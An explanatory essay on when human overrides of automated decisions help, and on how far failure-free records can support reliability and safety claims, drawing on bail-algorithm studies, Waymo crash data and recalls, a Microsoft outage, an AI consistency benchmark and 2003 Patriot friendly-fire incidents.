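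The law in this city allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so other concerns, such as a defendant's job or children, don't justify their overrides. Measuring misconduct by new arrests may favor the algorithm, because its designers built it to predict arrests. An arrest reflects what the police did, which is not always a good guide to what the defendant did. But Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, so this bias explains at most part of the gap.

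The better and worse judges had similar demographics, political affiliations and years of experience, and they overrode the algorithm at similar rates. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the worse judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted to unrelated events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on release, they became less willing to release other, low-risk defendants.

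Judges who often override recommendations, sometimes badly, can still be influenced by them in other cases. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 40%.

Watching judges more closely does not seem to help. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote and returned to normal soon afterwards, but misconduct hardly changed. Like the Polish advisers who feared their supervisors, these judges seem to have been protecting themselves, since few voters blame a judge for following a recommendation to detain.

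### A remote answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo robotaxi coming the other way stopped. It then sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, who replied "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and nobody was hurt. The account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is preliminary, but the sequence of events is clear.

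This was a false change in the terms used above, because the car was acting correctly until a person's answer led it to pass the bus. Waymo had already recalled its cars over other illegal passes of school buses, so this case doesn't show that its software is generally more reliable than people. People driving five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop.

The NTSB gives no reason for the agent's answer. A poor picture, haste and a simple slip are all possible, and each would call for a different remedy. Any of them was dangerous because one wrong word was enough to set the car moving. The car could have been designed to stay where it was unless two agents separately confirmed that there was no bus. If each wrongly said "No" once in 50 times, and their mistakes were independent, both would do so once in 2,500. Two people looking at the same unclear video would not make independent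 mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller, but the second check would add only a short delay when the car is in front of something that looks like a school bus.

### When a human override is still justified

The break-even condition assumes that all errors are equally harmful, which was plainly not true in Austin. If an error by the system does *k* times as much harm as an error by the reviewer, the limit on *f* becomes *k* times as high. In the example with 10,000 decisions, the reviewer creates 199 errors to fix 30, so the review is worthwhile if each error fixed does more than about 6.6 times as much harm as each error created. That is quite possible in fraud review, where saving an honest driver's livelihood may justify letting several drivers keep some padded fares.

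When one kind of mistake does more harm than another, an organisation can limit the reviewer's powers accordingly. For example, it can let one person stop a dangerous action but require more than one to restart it. Similarly, it could let a fraud reviewer cancel blocks but not add them. Reviewers with these limits still make mistakes, but mostly of the less harmful kind.

However, a person is not always needed to account for one kind of error being worse than another. A court that considers wrongful detention much worse than a missed court date can raise the score at which the algorithm recommends detention. This makes every decision more lenient without asking a judge to guess which defendants deserve it. The reply therefore does little to defend the judges in the bail study, who were worse than the algorithm at telling high-risk defendants from low-risk ones even after the comparison accounted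 for how lenient each judge was.

A stronger defence of overrides is that people sometimes have information the machine lacks. The best 10% of judges seem to have succeeded by using such information, as would an analyst who learns that the bridge was closed. But the other judges had access to the same kinds of information and mostly used it badly. Angelova and colleagues also cite research on hiring by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in which managers who often overrode a test's recommendations made worse hires. Those managers had met the candidates and presumably felt they knew something the test didn't capture.

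If reviewers record why they override, an organisation can later check which kinds of override turned out well and decide what the software should learn. The records would distinguish an override made because a bridge was closed from one based on a vague feeling about the driver. They would also help to identify good reviewers, which can't be done by seniority, at least among these judges. Recording a reason has to be quick, or reviewers will leave the machine's answer alone, as the Polish advisers did. Angelova and colleagues also suggest training, such as teaching judges to consider a defendant's finances when setting bail.

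Another argument for human intervention doesn't depend on accuracy. Someone who loses a benefit or a job may be owed an answer from a person who has listened to them and will take responsibility for the result. The experiments above don't count against this argument because they didn't measure it. The person who answers needs the power to change the result, and *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025), a study of what affected people regard as fair, includes that condition in its definition of human intervention.

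This argument justifies a hearing for everyone who wants one, which is much less than a review of all 10,000 decisions. People the system has wronged are probably more likely to ask, so the reviewer would see cases with a higher error rate, where review does more good. If a few hearings replace a correct decision with a wrong one, that may be acceptable in exchange for letting people be heard about a benefit or a job. It would not be acceptable in a case like Überlingen, where the passengers' only interest in the decision was that it keep the two aircraft apart.

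## What a measured reliability figure shows

Human review can do more harm than good when software is rarely wrong, so an organisation needs to know how often its software fails before deciding where people should step in. Usually its only evidence is a record of past performance, and a record with no failures is weaker evidence of reliability than most people expect.

### What a failure rate describes

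A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the amount of use, such as the number of decisions, hours of operation or miles driven. The right measure depends on what the system does. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the example of a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system, which may sit idle for years but must have a low probability of failing when it is needed. For an airline booking system, the share of time it is down matters more. For flight-control software, they suggest a rate per flight instead of per hour, because dangerous failures are most likely at take-off and landing.

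Software doesn't wear out, so it is a little odd to speak of its failure rate. The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program either meets its specification or doesn't. It seems to fail at random because its inputs arrive in an unpredictable order and only some of them reach a fault. The failure rate therefore depends on both the program and its inputs, and it can change when the mix of inputs changes, even if the code stays the same.

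### The rule of three

Suppose the driver platform investigates 3,000 of its automatic blocks and finds that every one was right. The true error rate could still be above zero. If each block is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all 3,000 are right is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. With any higher error rate, the chance of finding no errors would be below 5%, so about 0.1% is the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate.

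The same calculation works for any number of trials, *n*, without a failure:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and the result is called the rule of three. If the platform had found one wrong block, the 3 would be 4.7, and with three it would be 7.8.

The bound is an upper confidence limit, so the true error rate of software that has made 3,000 correct blocks could be as low as one in a million. The bound also doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the error rate is below 0.1%, because that probability depends partly on what the platform had reason to believe before it checked. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, for an observer with no prior opinion, a program that has run for a time *t*₀ without failure has a *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) chance of running for a further time *t* without failure. A program that has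 run for 1,000 hours without a fault therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and one chance in ten of running for another 9,000.

### How small rates add up

Even when each action is very reliable, a long run of actions can still be likely to include a failure. If each action independently succeeds with probability 99.9%, the chance that 1,000 actions all succeed is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

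| Success rate per action | 10 actions without a failure | 100 actions | 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

How much a small failure rate matters depends on whether one failure spoils the rest. A platform that blocks 1,000 drivers a day with 99.9% accuracy will wrongly block about one a day, which an appeals office can handle. At the same accuracy per step, an AI agent doing a 1,000-step job that any single error could ruin would fail nearly two times out of three. To finish that job 95% of the time, the agent would need a failure rate of about one step in 19,500. By the rule of three, its developers would have to watch it complete about 58,000 steps without a failure to claim that rate with 95% confidence.

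### Where testing runs out

Testing cannot practically demonstrate the reliability required of the most dangerous systems. Littlewood and Strigini say the most frequently quoted requirement is that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Such a strict limit is reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

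Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the average time to first failure is ten billion hours, so a single copy would run for more than 1.1 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and it would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

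Developers can fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement, but reaching the target this way can still take impractically long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.08% over its first six bugs. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testing first finds the faults that cause frequent failures, and those that remain cause failures only rarely. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, the average time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a clean record before the repair is weaker evidence of the program's reliability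 afterwards.

Other kinds of evidence are of limited help. If a company's development method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all of *n* earlier projects, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it will do so again at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), assuming the projects are comparable and nobody had a prior opinion. Eight successes out of eight give 90%, which leaves a 10% chance that the next system will not be reliable enough, far more than one in a billion. Engineers can also argue from an analysis of the design, but Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses are often wrong. One example is Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS, which assumed that pilots would react in a particular way.

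According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of safety software but states that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

Systems that receive inputs infrequently are a partial exception. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month, and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, about 16 days of testing would be enough for the same target. They set this case aside because flight-control software handles ten or more inputs every second. The calculation is more encouraging for a system that decides on loans or suspensions, since its owner can replay years of old cases overnight. But somebody still has to know the right answer to each case, and the old cases have to resemble the new ones.

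Extremely reliable products do exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. But people knew how reliable the switches were only because a great many were in use.

### Counting miles

*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, Americans had 1.09 road deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to show, with 95% confidence, that they match or beat those rates.

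| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than the human one, if the test has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| A rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The top row uses the rule of three, dividing 3 by human drivers' fatality rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. The required distance grows quickly as the difference between the car and human drivers shrinks, reaching 215 billion miles for a car 5% better than people at avoiding deaths.

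Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot prove that a car is safe before it goes on sale. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) argued that the real test is wide deployment, because a fleet of 10,000 cars could cover in six weeks the distance that takes 100 cars more than 12 years, and that overly strict standards could prevent that deployment. But wide deployment makes the people sharing the road part of the test. Kalra and Paddock's answer was to start with pilot projects and have regulators revise the rules as results come in.

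### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a person at the wheel, almost exactly the distance in the top row of that table. The company publishes its crash statistics and the data behind them. It reports 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, and 82% fewer that caused any injury, than human drivers covering the same distance in the same places.

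Waymo estimates the human crash rate for the comparison from police crash records and traffic estimates in the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because crowded streets have more crashes. It counts crashed vehicles per mile instead of crashes per mile, because an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles and counting each crash once would understate the human rate by nearly half. For injuries of any severity, it also raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

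That last correction favours Waymo, but not by enough to explain the result. It raises the human rate from about 2.6 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, against 0.67 for Waymo. Without it, Waymo's rate would still be around 74% lower. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars, which makes it fairly easy to beat. But when a study of insurance claims by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re limited the comparison to newer cars, the reduction in injury claims barely changed, from 92% to 90%.

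Waymo shows its confidence intervals only as bars on graphs, but its other figures are enough to approximate them. Its cars had about 183 injury crashes where the benchmark predicts about 1,024, which gives a 95% interval for the reduction of roughly 79% to 85%. They had about 3 serious-injury crashes where the benchmark predicts about 58. A count of 3 is consistent with an underlying average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, so the interval for that reduction is wider, at roughly 85% to 99%. Neither interval includes uncertainty in the benchmark, so the true uncertainty is greater.

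A count of 3 is also sensitive to misclassification. Waymo relies on police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and marks a case as "unknown" if it has not obtained the report in time. Three more serious cases among the unknowns would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%, which would still be excellent.

Results for single cities are weaker. The crash counts below are calculated from Waymo's published rates, and the bounds come from the rule of three for zero crashes and its equivalents for one and two.

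| Serious-injury crashes | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | 95% upper bound per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo lists a 100% reduction in this type of crash for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The evidence of a reduction is strong in Los Angeles and borderline in Austin. In Atlanta, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would be expected to have about two such crashes, so it could have had none by luck.

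Deaths are rarer still, and Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about them, so it gives no separate figure for fatal crashes. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on Waymo's death rate would be 1.11 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate of 1.09. This comparison is rough, because the national rate includes freeways and counts people, not vehicles. Waymo instead offers simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in which its software replaced the driver who started the crash and avoided all of them. That is encouraging, but a simulation of known crashes can't include a new kind of crash that only a driverless car would cause.

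Waymo's crash statistics exclude freeways, where its cars have driven little. They also exclude crashes in which its car was legally parked and crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed to them. Police data on human drivers leave out the same two kinds of crash, so these exclusions keep the comparison fair, but they make the absolute numbers a little too low. Illegally passing a school bus without hitting anyone isn't counted. Because Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for help, the crash rates measure the cars and staff together, including any staff mistakes.

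Outside researchers have found a similar pattern, with smaller reductions for minor crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than among human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Austin was the exception, with a higher rate for Waymo than for human drivers. Waymo's good injury figures for Austin cover different years and different kinds of crash, so the two results do not conflict, but a result from one city may not hold in another. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which avoids the need to estimate mileage. This method cannot measure how often driverless cars crash, but the results agree with the finding that they do especially well at intersections.

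The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the same city streets seems very strong to me. The evidence on serious injuries is strong for the fleet as a whole but thin in the newer cities, and the evidence on deaths is still mostly indirect.

### Three assumptions

All these bounds assume that the trials are independent, that the system does not change, and that its operating conditions (the mix of inputs and circumstances in use) match those in the record.

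Cases are not independent when many of them are nearly identical. If the driver platform's 3,000 correct blocks came from 30 fraud rings, each with 100 near-identical accounts, the record is closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, and the upper bound on the error rate is closer to 10% than to 0.1%.

Waymo's figures fit the second assumption only loosely, because they combine miles from many releases of its software. Separating the releases would leave too few miles for each, and researchers routinely pool data in this way when they study features such as automatic braking. The pooled figures are a fair measure of how Waymo's cars have performed so far, but they are weaker evidence about the latest release. That release would need about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash before the rule of three put its rate below the human rate. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so it can collect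 that evidence fairly soon, but only with passengers on board. Before a release, it relies on tests and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped. The cities in the data also get hardly any snow, so no number of dry miles in Phoenix can put a bound on the crash rate in a Minneapolis winter.

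### Three months without a fault

A global Microsoft outage in November 2026 demonstrated the last assumption on a large scale. In July, Microsoft's engineers had changed the software on the gateway servers that carry Microsoft 365 traffic, to fix an earlier problem. They released the change gradually over several weeks and saw nothing wrong. It then ran worldwide for more than three months without causing trouble, according to Microsoft's preliminary report, as described in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026).

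The change had a defect that appeared only under certain kinds of heavy load, when processes competing for the same locked resource delayed each other until the server stopped responding. Microsoft had run load tests, but only on older, weaker hardware, which was less prone to the problem.

Ross Kelly reported in *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) that customers around the world began to lose access on 12 November. About 15 hours before the main outage, a fault in the Teams messaging service had moved its traffic onto the gateway that also handles email, which changed the amount and pattern of the load. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of service for an unrelated reason, so each remaining server carried about 16% more load. The gateway was in this state when the busiest hours of the American day began.

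As servers stopped responding, automatic traffic management redirected users to healthy ones. That is normally the right response, but here it triggered the same defect in the healthy servers. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers had stopped responding, leaving the rest to carry the full load. Engineers restarted some, but the servers failed again when traffic returned. The disruption lasted around 24 hours and affected millions of accounts.

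The bound Microsoft could have drawn from its clean record on the day before depends on what counts as a trial. If each day is a trial, a hundred days without a failure give an upper bound of 3% per day, or nearly one failure a month, which is not very reassuring. Counting each request instead gives a tiny but misleading bound, because a million requests on a quiet afternoon don't test what happens when servers are overloaded. The record may have contained no trials of the combination of load and missing capacity that arose in November, and the rule of three gives no bound when *n* is zero.

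Microsoft could have learned more from a few hours of heavy load on its current hardware than from another three months of ordinary use. This is easier to see in hindsight, since a test team can't try every combination of faults. But low spare capacity and traffic moving between gateways are both ordinary events in a large network, and a team could have tested them together.

### Right once and right every time

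An AI model can answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next, but a headline accuracy score usually comes from a single try at each question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency as well. Its test has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. The researchers put each question to 18 models six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would be right every time.

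| What the model has to do | Best model (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Top five models |
|---|---|---|
| Answer one question once | 97.8% | 96% to 98% |
| Answer the same question correctly four times | 97.5% | 94% to 98% |
| Answer all four variants correctly, four times each | 92.4% | 80% to 92%, average 86% |

The 86% is the share of families in which a model gets all 16 answers right. Small differences in single-try scores become large ones on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on whole families. Refusals, which count as failures, made up about 4 points of the larger gap.

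These results also show that GPT-6.2 Astra's answers are closer to independent across variants of a question than across repeated tries at the same one. If repeated tries were independent, a single-try accuracy of 97.8% would give the model a 91% chance of answering a question correctly four times in a row and a 70% chance of getting all 16 tries right. It did much better on both, because it tends to get a given question right every time or wrong every time. For a family of four variants, independent answers at 97.5% accuracy each would give a 90% chance of getting all four right, close to the 92.4% that the model scored. Kelly and colleagues found the same across the leading models, where failing one variant only weakly predicted failing the others.

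Running a model ten times on each of 100 cases produces 1,000 results but gives much less information than running it once on each of 1,000 different cases, which takes the same effort.

The scores don't apply directly to everyday work. The test used only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed, so ordinary questions should produce fewer errors. Individual volunteers working without tools answered the original question from each family correctly 91% of the time, below the single-try scores of the best models. Nobody tested whether people would be consistent over 16 answers.

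Reliability depends heavily on the kind of task. Misreading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all the models, and letting a model reason for longer did little to reduce these errors. With more reasoning, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from 55% to 97.5% of families on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. A platform that used such a model to read drivers' photographs of closed roads should not rely on the model's arithmetic score.

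The platform could run each photograph through the model several times and send the case to an analyst if the answers disagree. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family scores came from questions that a model got right on some runs and wrong on others, and repeated runs would expose many of those. The other half came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs. The answers for such a photograph would agree, so the platform would not send the case to an analyst.

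## Why a reliable system can be unsafe in the field

A reliability figure, even one based on enough trials, measures only how often a system meets its specification. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents in computer-controlled systems, argued in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a different property, and that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

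### Reliable but dangerous, unreliable but harmless

Leveson distinguishes reliability from safety, which is a property of the whole system. An engineer can test the reliability of a single valve in a plant by comparing its behaviour with its specification. But nobody can tell whether the valve is safe without knowing what flows through it, what it connects to and who works nearby. The plant can therefore hurt someone even when every part works exactly as designed.

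Sometimes a reliable system is unsafe because its designers specified the wrong behavior. Leveson describes a chemical reactor in which a computer controlled the supply of catalyst and cooling water. Its programmers had instructions to make the computer leave every valve as it was and sound an alarm if anything went wrong in the plant. One day a signal that a gearbox was low on oil arrived just after the computer had added the catalyst and before it had fully opened the cooling water. The computer held the water at a trickle, as programmed, and the reactor overheated and vented its contents into the air.

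In other cases, parts that work well separately interact badly. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in December 1999, and investigators concluded that the most probable cause was a false signal from the landing legs. Sensors in the legs were meant to signal touchdown so that the software could switch off the engines. Engineers knew that the jolt when the legs unfolded, high above the surface, could produce a brief false signal, but the software's written requirements did not mention it. The software probably stored the signal, treated it as a landing once it began checking for one, and cut the engines about 40 metres up.

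An unreliable system can also be safe. Engineers design railway signals to turn red when they lose power or detect a fault in their own circuits. A line whose signals fail every week is unreliable, but the failures are safe because they stop the trains. This works only while drivers take the red light seriously, since staff who get used to waving trains past broken signals may eventually wave one past a signal that is correctly showing red.

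Reliability is still a large part of safety in systems that have no harmless way to fail, such as an aircraft's engine controls.

### Would a complete specification close the gap?

An engineer might reply that the reactor's specification was incomplete. If it had prohibited overheating, the computer would have violated it, and the accident would count as an ordinary reliability failure. On this view, the difference between reliability and safety depends only on how carefully people write specifications.

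The reply is logically right, because a system that always met a specification ruling out every unacceptable harm would be safe. But a programmer cannot implement "never overheat" directly. Someone has to turn it into rules for individual valves, and the accident came from one of those rules. To write a better rule, the designers would have had to foresee an oil alarm in the short interval between the catalyst and the water. A plant with 50 alarms and 30 stages in each batch has 1,500 combinations of alarm and stage, and over 36,000 more if two alarms can sound together. The designers have to find the few dangerous combinations among them.

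A reliability record counts departures from the written specification, so it is little help in finding flaws in the specification itself. Suppose a plant has a rule that causes harm only if a certain alarm sounds at a certain moment. The plant could run for ten years without that happening and have a perfect record, but the rule would be just as dangerous. The setting can also change after the specification is written, when a company moves a system to a new city or connects it to a new program.

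The objection does explain how industries get safer. After each accident, engineers can add a requirement that nobody had thought of, and commercial aviation has improved partly in this way. That is a good reason to look hard for missing requirements, but it doesn't justify treating a reliability figure measured against the existing ones as evidence of safety.

### The Patriot batteries of 2003

A Patriot air defence battery tracks objects by radar, and its computer classifies them as aircraft or various kinds of missile. The operators can fire manually or let the computer fire automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March one hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew, and on 2 April another hit a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq, killing the pilot. Between these two incidents, an American F-16's instruments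 warned of a radar lock, and its pilot fired at the source, which was a Patriot radar, but nobody was hurt.

A British military Board of Inquiry reported in 2004 that the computer had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The screen showed the battery's crew a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

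The Tornado met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so on this point the software worked as specified. The problem was the criteria, which engineers had made broad enough to cover missiles from all over the world. The Board thought the criteria should have been based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The crew could have held fire. The Board believed that a delay would probably have led the computer to reclassify the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had drilled them on generic threats instead of false alarms. Waiting would also have been dangerous if the missile had been real. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and lacked a wider picture of the airspace.

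A person chose to fire on the Tornado, but according to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the computer fired on the F/A-18. Crews had begun keeping their launchers on standby so that the computer could not fire even in automatic mode. When a false ballistic missile track appeared, an officer told a battery to bring its launchers to ready. The computer was still in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The officer had meant only to prepare, but the order removed the last thing preventing the computer from firing.

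In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. The batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. The board found that the system was operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust the software. That makes sense under a heavy missile attack, but this war had few missiles and about 41,000 friendly flights.

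Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or one in every 20,500. They engaged only nine missiles, so nearly one in five of their engagements was against their own side. Friendly aircraft were so common, and enemy missiles so rare, that even a tiny error rate made a large share of engagements mistakes. Testing could hardly have revealed a rate that low. By the rule of three, showing that the Patriot would shoot down fewer than one friendly aircraft in 20,500 flights would take about 61,500 flights without a mistake.

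Testing had revealed some of the causes, though. The reviewers noted that the electronic identification equipment had performed poorly in many training exercises, and were puzzled that nobody had fixed it. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, wrote in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that tests before the war had also exposed classification errors, but that the crews' training did not cover them. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

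### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same streets, but in the autumn of 2025 they began driving past stopped school buses. The company's explanation is in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety.

Waymo had built its cars to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles, including buses, and for some time this feature did not cause the problem. A software release dated 20 August 2025 then changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car moved off to clear the way while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Each feature had a sensible purpose, as the leg sensors and the landing software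 did on Mars.

The miles Waymo had driven before this release were therefore weak evidence of how its cars would behave around buses afterwards. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the fleet had passed 100 million miles in July. The regulator opened its investigation on 17 October after a media report from Atlanta. A car there had stopped for a bus, then steered around its front, close to children getting off, and continued down its other side. Because the fleet was adding about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought there had probably been other cases.

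By then Waymo's engineers were looking into a rise in such events. The company released a correction between 5 and 17 November so that its cars would no longer prioritize clearing the way over waiting for a bus. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It reported no collisions and 12 citations, all for events between 25 September and 14 November.

The violations continued. One in January 2026 followed a remote worker's wrong answer, and the NTSB lists another violation two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether the recall had fixed the defect. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes the regulator's finding that most of the incidents came after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the correction.

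That finding is consistent with a large drop in the monthly incident rate. NHTSA withheld the total from the public version of its filing (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026), so outsiders cannot calculate the rate. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the correction was complete. If NHTSA counted incidents until it opened the query, the period after the correction includes roughly nine months of school. At a constant rate, over 80% of the incidents would fall in that period. If the true share were 60%, the monthly rate would have dropped by about two thirds.

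Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). If so, that is good evidence of improvement, because at the earlier rate of 12 citations in seven weeks, even two months of school without one would be very unlikely. But citations depend on someone recording the violation. Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on bystanders.

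The November correction may not have worked as Waymo described it, even if it brought a large improvement. Waymo told NHTSA that it had fixed the defect in every affected car, but the cars kept passing buses. The later incidents may have had other causes, as the January one partly did, and one purpose of the query is to find them.

### Closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo's record on freeways is worse because its corrections failed there more than once. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

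Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars had failed to recognise the construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, prioritise them over other hazards more often and slow the car when it detected a possible zone. Freeway trips resumed from 25 June.

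The next closed-lane incidents in Waymo's filings came about three months later. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In early November three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. On another freeway, a car tried to get past police officers who were slowing the traffic behind them.

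California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. A department spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the cars' repeated entries into active construction zones, where people were working, posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department will lift the restriction once Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

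On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering its 4,488 driverless vehicles. The first concerns closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo has no final remedy yet, so it is keeping the cars off freeways for now. The second concerns police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the second recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software for that problem by 6 November.

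### A good average and a known failure

Waymo defends its cars by saying they prevent many injuries. When it announced the school-bus recall, a spokesperson said that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). The company also reports no collisions from the school-bus defect or the closed-lane incidents. If the cars were taken off the road and people drove instead, more pedestrians, including children, would probably get hurt.

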